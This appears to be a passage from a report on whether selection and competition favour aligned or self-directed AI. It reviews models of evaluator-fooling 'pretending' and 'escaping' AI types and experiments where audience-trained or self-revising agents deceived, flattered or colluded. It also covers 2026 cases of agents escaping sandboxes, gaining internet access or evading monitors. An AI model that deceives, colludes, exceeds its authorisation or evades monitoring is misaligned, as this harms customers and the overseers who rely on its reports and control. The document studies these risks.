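Suppose a shock hits in one cycle out of 50 (p = 0.02), helping people reduces an instance's output by 5% (c = 0.05), and people offer no reward in normal times (B = 0). If people target perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself, only the hedge remains, and selection favours an aligned share of 0.02 ÷ 0.05, or 40%.

An example with 50 cycles and one shock, where each restored instance leaves one successor, shows why a mixture wins. A lineage that never helps people grows fastest until the shock, then disappears. A fully aligned lineage survives the shock intact but makes 5% fewer copies in each of the other 49 cycles. A lineage that is 40% aligned makes only 2% fewer copies in those cycles and loses 60% of its instances in the shock. By the end, it is 1.8 times as large as the fully aligned lineage.

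The table shows what happens if people make mistakes or the lineage can partly restore itself. The middle columns give the aligned share that selection favours without any reward. The last column gives the reward that guarantees full alignment.

| Targeting accuracy (s) | hA/hH = 0 | hA/hH = 0.1 | hA/hH = 0.2 | hA/hH = 0.3 | Reward for full alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 11% | 5% |
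| 90% | 28% | 16% | 3% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 80% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

At 90% accuracy, alignment disappears once the lineage's ability to restore itself reaches about 23% of what people can do for it. With perfect accuracy, it disappears at about 41%. Below about 78% accuracy, selection favours no alignment at all, even if the lineage depends completely on people after a shock.

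At 90% accuracy, a reward in normal times worth 6.25% of normal output guarantees full alignment, however well the lineage can restore itself. If it can't restore itself at all, a 3% reward raises the aligned share from 28% to 65%, and about 4% is enough for full alignment. People who pay a little more for helpful systems every month therefore have much more influence than people who only rescue them after a rare disaster.

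The example partly supports both sides. Boudry and Friederich are right that selection by people can produce helpful AI, even when helping puts the AI at a disadvantage. But people must recognise which systems help them and keep supporting those systems, and moderate errors can completely remove the incentive to help.

### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage could spend its resources on backups and spare hardware instead of on people. At 90% accuracy, an instance that gives up 5% of its output to help people gains 0.8 × hH in expected restoration after a shock. If spending the same 5% on backups would gain it more, selection favours backups and the aligned share drops straight to zero. An improvement in backup technology could therefore end alignment suddenly, even if people still targeted restoration just as accurately.

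The incentive can also disappear as the number of AIs grows. Suppose people can do only a fixed amount of restoration, and a lineage's own ability to restore itself is 5% of what people provide to each instance. At 90% accuracy, selection favours an aligned share of 22%. If the AI population grows fivefold, each instance gets a fifth as much help from people, so that 5% rises to 25% and the aligned share falls to zero. If the AI population can keep growing without people, shocks may bring alignment back for a time, but it eventually disappears for good. In a simulation where the population couldn't grow without people, shocks repeatedly reduced it, and alignment returned each time.

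People may also stop targeting their support at helpful systems, because checking which systems were helpful takes time and money. Lo and Zhao imagine two kinds of people, those who check and those who support all systems alike. If everyone benefits equally from the resulting alignment, the people who don't check do better, and checking eventually dies out. Checking is then what economists call a public good, because nobody can keep its benefits from those who don't check.

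If the people who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. In the worked example, if the lineage can't restore itself and the people who check never make a mistake, at least 55% of people must check before selection favours any alignment. If they are right 90% of the time, the minimum is 69%. An even larger share must check before checking is worthwhile for the people who do it.

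In the model, people inherit the habit of checking and spread it by having more children, which would take generations. Companies can change their habits much faster, for better or worse, and a government could pay for the checks. But a company faces a similar problem when it chooses an agent. If it spends a month on testing, it pays for all of that testing, but rivals that skip the tests also benefit because developers have to worry about careful buyers. Each company may therefore leave the testing to others.

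This is a coordination failure, and it affects the part of the process that the domestication argument relies on. Selection favours selfish AI if too few buyers are willing to pay to tell it apart from helpful AI, even if no buyer wants selfish AI.

### Penalties that reward pretending

While people still control which systems get copied, they can also penalise those they judge to be self-directed, for example by refusing to deploy them or giving them less computing power. Lo and Zhao leave out shocks and rewards and compare four types of AI under such a penalty. A self-directed type carries on as before, a compliant type helps people, a pretending type only looks helpful to evaluators, and an escaping type finds ways to copy itself outside human control.

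In their example, helping people reduces an instance's output by 10%, pretending reduces it by 15% and escaping reduces it by 20%. The evaluators misjudge 10% of self-directed and compliant instances, but pretending and escaping always work. The table shows how fast each type grows compared with a self-directed type that faces no penalty. With a 30% penalty, an instance judged to be self-directed loses 30% of its copies.

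| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretending |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A smaller penalty doesn't deter self-directed behaviour, and a larger one seriously harms compliant instances that evaluators misjudge, while pretenders avoid it entirely. With a 90% penalty, the population would look almost perfectly aligned to evaluators, although most of it would be pretending.

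More accurate evaluation helps a great deal. If the error rate fell from 10% to 5%, compliance would grow fastest at any penalty above about 11%. But if pretending took less effort than helping, no penalty would make compliance grow fastest. This supports Hendrycks's warning that selection can reward an AI for merely appearing useful.

Even if penalties produce helpful AI, it may not last once people lose control over copying. Suppose helping people leaves a system with 5% fewer copies each cycle, people can't tell which systems help them, and AI goes through 50 cycles in a human generation. The number of fully aligned instances would then fall by about 92% relative to self-directed ones over that generation.

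The decline is slower if people still reward the right systems some of the time. In three simulated cases, the aligned share averaged at least 87% over the first human generation after control ended. Its long-run levels were 48%, 38% and 20%, but it typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to them. Observers could see decades of good behaviour and wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

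### Alignment that is too weak for human survival

Selection may favour some alignment but not enough to keep people alive. To study this, Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow without AI, that aligned AI activity makes it grow faster, and that self-directed AI activity slows its growth or makes it shrink. Both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people.

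Suppose each unit of self-directed activity does half as much harm as a unit of aligned activity does good, and there is no upper limit to AI's influence. People then need at least a third of AI activity to be aligned. In the worked example with perfect targeting, a lineage with 5% as much ability to restore itself as people have to restore it would be 35% aligned, which is just enough. If that ability rises to 10%, the aligned share falls to 30%. People still benefit from that share, but they eventually die out if the AI population can outgrow them without their help.

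The outcome can depend on luck. If a larger human population can provide more restoration, the incentive to help people rises and falls with the size of that population. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that began with the same populations but had different random shocks. In 52% of them, alignment rose above the required level within ten human generations, after which people continued to thrive. In one successful run, AI suffered five shocks in the first human generation, which gave the human population time to grow, compared with only one shock in that generation in a run where people died out.

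In this model, AI that depends entirely on people to restore it cannot wipe them out. As people become fewer, they restore fewer instances, so each shock destroys more of the AI population and reduces the harm AI does. This dependence gives people some protection even when selection favours too little alignment.

Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of values for the shock probability, the alignment cost, targeting accuracy and the share of alignment people need. When AI could not restore itself and people gave no rewards in normal times, selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4% of combinations. A reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%. When they instead chose more favourable ranges for all four quantities, it rose to 99.7%.

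Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, and they warn that nobody has a record of the kind of failure that the shock probability describes, so these percentages are not probabilities of human survival. The exercise is more useful for comparing remedies. Changing the range of any one quantity raised the result to at most 20.1%, so no single improvement of this kind was enough.

### What counts as aligned

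"Aligned" has an unusual meaning in this model, where it refers to providing a costly service to people, whatever the system is trying to do and whatever its owner wants. Suppose a company tells its AI to spend all the company's revenue on running more copies of the AI. If the AI obeys, it is intent-aligned with the company but counts as self-directed in the model. If it disobeyed and spent the money on public health, it would count as aligned. The model therefore helps us judge whether selection favours AI that benefits people, but not whether it favours AI that obeys its owner.

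When the people who receive the service are also the customers, and they pay enough to cover the cost of the work, rB is at least c and selection favours helping them. But this gives the AI no reason to help workers, regulators or neighbours who pay nothing, and it could serve its customers perfectly while lying to everyone else.

The mixtures in the worked example also require instances of the same lineage to act independently. If they all act alike in each cycle, selection favours either full alignment or none. The lineage with no reward and no ability to restore itself, which was 28% aligned at 90% accuracy, would instead have no alignment at that accuracy and full alignment above about 92.5%. Copies of one model often share training and instructions, so acting alike could be the more realistic case. A small change in how accurately people judge AI could then switch a lineage between no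 alignment and full alignment.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) makes a different assumption about what AI systems inherit. Its AIs design their own successors, which may be quite unlike them after a single generation. Human breeders would have trouble preserving a trait in such a population. But the AIs in this model can't change how they design successors in response to human behaviour, so we can't use it to learn whether rewards would lead them to build helpful ones.

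In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), Brennan, Lo and Zhao study how selection and learning affect an agent's choice between performing a task well and following rules of conduct. This choice is closer to Hendrycks's concern about side-constraints, because an agent that breaks a rule may be more profitable for its owner.

Nobody has measured the quantities in Lo and Zhao's model, so it can't settle whether selection currently favours selfish or helpful AI. Researchers can't readily estimate how often an entire lineage will fail, but they could give buyers pairs of systems and record how often the buyers choose the one that serves them better. Buyers who were right 90% of the time could guarantee full alignment with a reward of 1.25 times its cost, while buyers who were right only 60% of the time would have to offer five times the cost.

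## Does competing for customers make models less aligned?

Competition acts on companies first. A firm that is losing customers may cut its prices without changing its AI model, in which case the pressure doesn't affect the model's alignment. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing adapts, from selection pressure, which affects which traits survive. They describe two kinds of selection on AI. Training adjusts a single model, while developers, consumers and regulators choose which models to use, copy or ban.

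Competitive pressure on a firm could affect how its model behaves in four ways. The firm could change what it rewards in training. Customers' choices between models could influence which ones the firm keeps. The firm could loosen the instructions it gives a model without retraining it. It could also let AI systems do more of the work of building the next model, which might inherit their faults.

A trait that results from competing for customers may go against the wishes of the firm that owns the system, the person using it, or only the public. Harm to the public alone isn't misalignment in the narrower sense.

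### Training on what audiences prefer

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a firm rewards its model for winning an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on both versions and each chose one.

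El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the version most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict each audience member's comments.

They then tested the models on 1,024 new items in each setting. Simulated audiences chose between messages from the trained model and messages from the same model before training, so a 50% win rate is a tie. GPT-4o judged whether each message misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

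| Setting | Model | Training | Win rate | Deceptive messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
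| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

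Populist rhetoric also increased in the election statements, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly more common, but stayed below 2% for both models.

The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49 with text feedback. The changes in sales were much smaller. Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27 with the same method. Each figure averages three rounds of judging, so we can't tell from it how much the results would vary if El and Zou trained the models again.

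El and Zou call the pattern "Moloch's Bargain", meaning competitive success that comes with a loss of alignment. Their abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from Llama models trained in different ways. The model that gained 6.3 points became only 6% more likely to mislead. With the same training, Qwen's misleading pitches increased by 57%, although its win rate hardly changed. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less deceptive. In the election results, every trained model won and deceived more often, which fits the idea of a bargain better.

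The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the trained models again won more often. Misleading pitches increased by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6%.

Real people also preferred a trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou note that real users might penalise invented claims if they can check them.

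The models did this despite instructions to be truthful. In one pitch for a watch case, a trained model praised the "soft and flexible silicone material", although the listing didn't mention silicone. If the seller meant the instruction to be truthful, the model is misaligned with the seller, who could also get into legal trouble over the false claim. If the seller cares only about sales, the model is intent-aligned and only the customer has reason to complain.

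### Would a monopolist get the same result?

In El and Zou's training, both versions of each message came from the same model. A monopolist could test two drafts of an advertisement on customers, train its model on the draft they preferred, and get the same result. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training on an audience's approval can increase deception, but it doesn't show that competition does.

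Competition could still affect whether a firm trains its model this way. Suppose 100 people each want one watch case, and two sellers serve 50 of them each. If one seller trains its model and gains the 5.9 points that Llama gained with text feedback, it sells about 56 cases. If the other seller then does the same, both return to 50 sales but make more false claims, which is a coordination failure. A monopolist would sell all 100 cases regardless of its pitches, so it would have no reason to train the model this way.

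But a monopolist does gain if a more persuasive pitch attracts people who would otherwise buy nothing, and it keeps all of those sales. A social media company without rivals would still earn more from advertising if people spent more time on its site. Rivals might even reduce deception by exposing one another's false claims. The effect of rivalry therefore probably differs between markets.

To measure the effect of competition, researchers could train some copies of a model to win customers from a competitor and other copies to persuade customers to buy from the only seller. A related question, which Hammond and colleagues list as unanswered, is whether agents rewarded for outperforming others become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for their own results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception by simulated bargaining agents and warns about training agents to maximise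 financial returns, which a firm could want to do with or without rivals.

A supplier can sometimes prevent this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election material through OpenAI's service, its system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on sales or social media material. However, a refusal has little effect if a campaign can download an open model and train that instead, as El and Zou did.

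### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update it examines added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

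Users' preferences also influenced the decision to release the update. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and trusted the users' response. After seeing how the update behaved, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

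The update was misaligned with its developer, because OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage flattery. It was arguably misaligned with users too, even those who clicked thumbs-up. Someone may enjoy hearing that quitting their job is a brave decision but still want an adviser who would tell them if it was a bad one. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

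OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after some users objected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some people had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing answers. OpenAI (2026) also mentions subscribers who needed more time to move their creative work to another model.

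When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, #keep4o campaigners objected again. Their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision an "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had started building their own versions.

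This history partly supports Hendrycks. Users' approval helped produce a trait the developer didn't want, and that approval outweighed expert testers' doubts. Users' emotional attachment then helped keep an old model in use for another six months, much as he predicted. People who make the homemade versions are also trying to copy a popular model's traits without its developer.

But OpenAI removed the most flattering version, the April update, within days, as Boudry and Friederich would expect of a company that controls which models survive. The later campaign was for GPT-4o in general, not for that update. OpenAI retired the model despite the campaign, when only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers.

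OpenAI doesn't mention competitors in its explanation of the April update. A company without rivals could also train on users' ratings and misread them, so the case is better evidence for the danger of rewarding approval than for the danger of competition.

### What a market keeps

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when profit alone determines which agents survive. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. They differed only in their written instructions.

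Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place. An AI model wrote the new agent's instructions by altering a copy of those used by one of the five most profitable agents. Neither the model nor the agents had information about what the market rewarded.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. To break even, an agent could write no more than 100 tokens per answer. In a third condition, the researchers randomly chose which two agents to replace each round and which instructions to copy. The table shows averages over ten runs of 25 rounds each.

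| Condition | Accuracy at start | At end | Tokens at start | At end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Claude solves such problems more accurately when it writes out its working, so agents that saved tokens also made more mistakes. Successful instructions in the token market included "Silence is mandatory" and "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation". Changes to the instructions can't alone explain the fall in accuracy, because when the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy if anything rose.

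Pilgrim and colleagues compare the inaccurate agents to Hendrycks's selfish AI, because the agents thrived while giving customers useless answers. But the researchers point out that no agent was pursuing its own interests. The agents followed their instructions and saved their owners money. An owner who wanted only profit would have had no complaint, but the customers did, because they paid for wrong answers. The market with fines is closer to Boudry's example of airlines, because mistakes are expensive in both.

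The agents also did not need to take customers from one another. An agent went bankrupt because of its own costs and errors, regardless of what the others earned. A monopolist that ran 20 agents, shut down the unprofitable ones and copied the rest would select for the same traits. Competition could make a real firm cut costs more aggressively, but the harmful selection requires only that the firm measures costs and ignores mistakes.

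### Looser instructions

A firm can also make an agent less careful by deliberately changing its instructions, as the managers in the opening case did. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied agents with no rules of conduct. In each of 20 simulated years, the agents, usually four, ran competing vending machines at the same location. They were told to run the business profitably, and their instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged dishonesty.

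The agents sent one another 2,583 emails. Li and colleagues used an AI classifier and the simulator's records to check them for false claims, manipulation, threats and attempts to fix prices. They counted 12.6% as misaligned. About 65% of these contained false claims, and about 21% involved collusion. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to join other sellers in charging $2.50 for standard items.

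Price-fixing can benefit an agent's owner at the expense of customers, so an agent that fixes prices may be intent-aligned if its owner doesn't mind breaking the law. The false claims are harder to interpret. Most were about past payments or deliveries, and 73% of those about payments came within a simulated day of the agent looking at its bank records. Li and colleagues could read summaries of the agents' reasoning for 218 of the misaligned emails, but only 33 confirmed a dishonest intention, mostly in cases of collusion. Many of the false claims may therefore have been mistakes, although the summaries could also have left out dishonest reasoning.

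The evidence that pressure made agents less honest is mixed. The odds of a misaligned email were 58% higher when the sender was low on stock, but the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant when Li and colleagues used either of two other AI classifiers. They found no effect of falling revenue, though they could test this on only 196 emails. Misaligned emails also became less common as the year went on. The strongest predictor was whether the other agent had recently sent a misaligned email, in which case the odds of a misaligned reply were 65% higher.

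Li and colleagues compared models' business results with and without competitors, but not their honesty. The average profit was $1,447 with competitors and $3,076 without them. The researchers also didn't test whether giving some agents strict rules reduced misconduct. The study shows that misconduct can appear when an owner asks only for profit, but not how much of it comes from competition and how much from the lack of such rules.

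An owner may not need to write the harmful instruction. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an AI system revised agents' instructions after each round of a simulated market, and the agents learned to collude. Collusion can raise the owner's profits at buyers' expense.

### AI that helps build its successors

Developers already use existing models to train new ones. OpenAI says it trains its models partly on ideal answers written by humans or by existing models. If a firm under competitive pressure let AI systems write more of these answers and grade more of the results, it could pass on a fault that neither it nor its users wanted. For example, a model that favors flattering answers might give higher grades to a successor that flatters.

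In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a much simpler version. Two agents competed for a contract. Each had a private description of its abilities, and GPT-4o chose the winner based only on what they claimed. Afterwards, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions to do better next time.

All six models that Ying and colleagues tested became more deceptive, even without permission to deceive. GPT-5 went from deceiving in 64% of its turns to 78%, and its win rate rose from 6% to 48%. A client who believed the false claims could hire an agent that couldn't do the work. The agent's owner might also suffer if the agent then had to fulfil the contract.

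However, the models were already deceptive before they rewrote their instructions, telling at least one falsehood in 84% or more of their sessions. Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that alternatives can't displace. But each agent revised its instructions only once, too little to show whether deception would last.

Guiding agents towards honesty didn't necessarily make them lose. When Ying and colleagues did this, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, but it still deceived in about 40% of its turns and made more separate false claims per session than before. The strategies that agents learned under this guidance were less successful in new situations. Qwen won 67% of new contracts after learning to be honest, compared with all of them after learning to deceive.

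These agents changed only their instructions. An AI system that helps train a successor could change the model itself, and those changes would be harder to read.

### Serving the seller or serving itself

The deception in these experiments mostly helps someone sell products, win votes or get a contract. Hendrycks makes the stronger claim that competition will produce AI with no motivation to cooperate with people, including its owner. El and Zou's tests can't support this claim, because they examined only messages that models wrote for an audience. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately ruled out planning by giving their agents no memory and no feedback.

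Training a model to deceive customers might still make it less loyal to the seller, much as learning to cheat on programming tests made Jose and Stastny's models misaligned in other ways. But it might only teach the model to exaggerate.

Researchers could test whether training on customers' approval leads to something like self-preservation by asking sales models to report their results when an honest report would lead the seller to replace them. If models trained on approval hid poor results more often than models trained to write accurate pitches, that would be evidence of this tendency. Researchers would still need to rule out a general habit of making results sound better than they are.

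Hammond and colleagues think competitive training could select for selfishness, dishonesty and spite, especially if developers reward agents for beating others or give them opposing goals. They present this as a possibility, based partly on human evolution. They also describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another and successful strategies passed to later generations. Agents based on Claude remained highly cooperative, while agents based on a GPT-4 model became less cooperative.

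Selection therefore had different effects on different models. Pilgrim and colleagues add that Vallinder and Hughes had no comparison group without selection, so the changes could have come from the way new agents wrote their strategies. Even if selection made some agents less generous, an agent that keeps its resources in a game may just be trying to win, which is weak evidence about whether it would turn against its owner.

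## Do developers and armed forces give up safety to keep up with rivals?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to work out how much safety it would be rational for a developer to give up when a rival is close behind. The events of 2026 provide some evidence of what real developers do, which we can't learn from experiments with sales pitches and simulated vending machines.

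### The race model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

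A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Skill matters more when the maximum capability, μ, is larger. A weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping precautions when μ is small, but usually can't when μ is large.

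Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival, so the team gains εse/μ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous. This matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the team loses ε/n.

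Teams stop cutting safety at s = μ/(en), where the gain from cutting further equals the loss. If μ is at least en, they choose total safety.

More rivals mean less caution because each team becomes less likely to win, and therefore less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, while the gain from cutting safety doesn't shrink in the same way. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60% and each team's expected payoff 0.24. If all five chose total safety, each could expect 0.6, but they fail to coordinate on this because any one of them could gain by cutting its precautions a little.

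The table gives the chance of disaster at the same enmity, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and his co-authors.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams reduces the danger in one case, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

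If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses total safety, a level of 1, but one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a level of 0.2.

These results depend on the generous assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to risk losing. Under that assumption, a team with no rivals would never cause a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the assumption, because they think no developer yet knows how to build a safe superintelligence. A commenter on the forum page *AI arms race* raised a different objection, that developers may need some safety precautions for their AI to work at all. Those precautions wouldn't slow a team down, so it would have no reason to drop them.

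### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to have a policy that didn't depend on what rivals did. The company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

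Anthropic blames a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

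Anthropic rewrote the policy partly for reasons other than competition. It had found its fixed lists of required controls too rigid, and it couldn't yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. Those are good reasons to change how the company judges safety, but they don't explain why its willingness to pause should depend on what other companies do.

The new policy makes that dependence explicit. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

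- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument too. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

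Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against careless rivals, the most dangerous situation in the race model. The second promise also requires strong evidence about all rivals, so a single secretive one could release Anthropic from it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that, in their model, sharing information about capability can make a race more dangerous. But Anthropic's promise depends on knowing about its rivals' safety measures, which a company could publish without revealing how close it is to winning.

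The change also applies directly to the risk of misaligned AI. Anthropic recommends that every developer whose AI has serious opportunities for sabotage make a strong argument that the AI won't use them to make a later catastrophe more likely. It promises only to publish what its own systems can do, how they tend to behave, how it monitors them and how much risk remains. It expects to meet the stronger standard but doesn't guarantee it. If it couldn't make the argument for a particular model, it could still continue if it judged that the benefits justified the risk and published its reasoning.

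This is good evidence that a developer made its restraint depend on its rivals, but weaker evidence that competition selects for misaligned AI, because a developer can relax a promise without releasing a model that the promise would have stopped. Companies also have an interest in blaming competitors for a change that makes their own work easier.

### Pauses after AI agents escaped

Developers paused work several times in 2026, usually after their own systems misbehaved. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

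In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

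A model that gets onto the internet against its developer's wishes is misaligned in the narrow sense, and OpenAI responded by stopping. It had a strong interest in doing so. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have sued or generated bad publicity. Boudry and Friederich would expect a company to act quickly, as OpenAI did, against AI that harms it.

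But an 11-day pause is little evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a six-month delay while a competitor overtook it.

The repairs also dealt mainly with the model's surroundings. Blocking internet access and patching software make it harder for a model to escape, but don't change whether it tries. To select against the tendency to try, a developer has to notice it and then retrain or discard the models that have it. OpenAI said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported that in a review earlier in the year they had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, The Straits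 Times reports, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI's decision about a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence of selection against misalignment. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved Astra's planned October release because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold in a very competitive market. Astra's traits could still spread if OpenAI builds its next model on it without removing the fault.

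OpenAI made restarting its training conditional on improvements to its own safeguards, not on its rivals pausing too. This counts against the strongest version of the structural argument, in which no company can exercise any restraint that its competitors don't match. But in the race model, a company that thinks it is well ahead can still pause, and we don't know how large OpenAI believed its lead to be.

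Semafor reported in February that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised that OpenAI would bring them in too.

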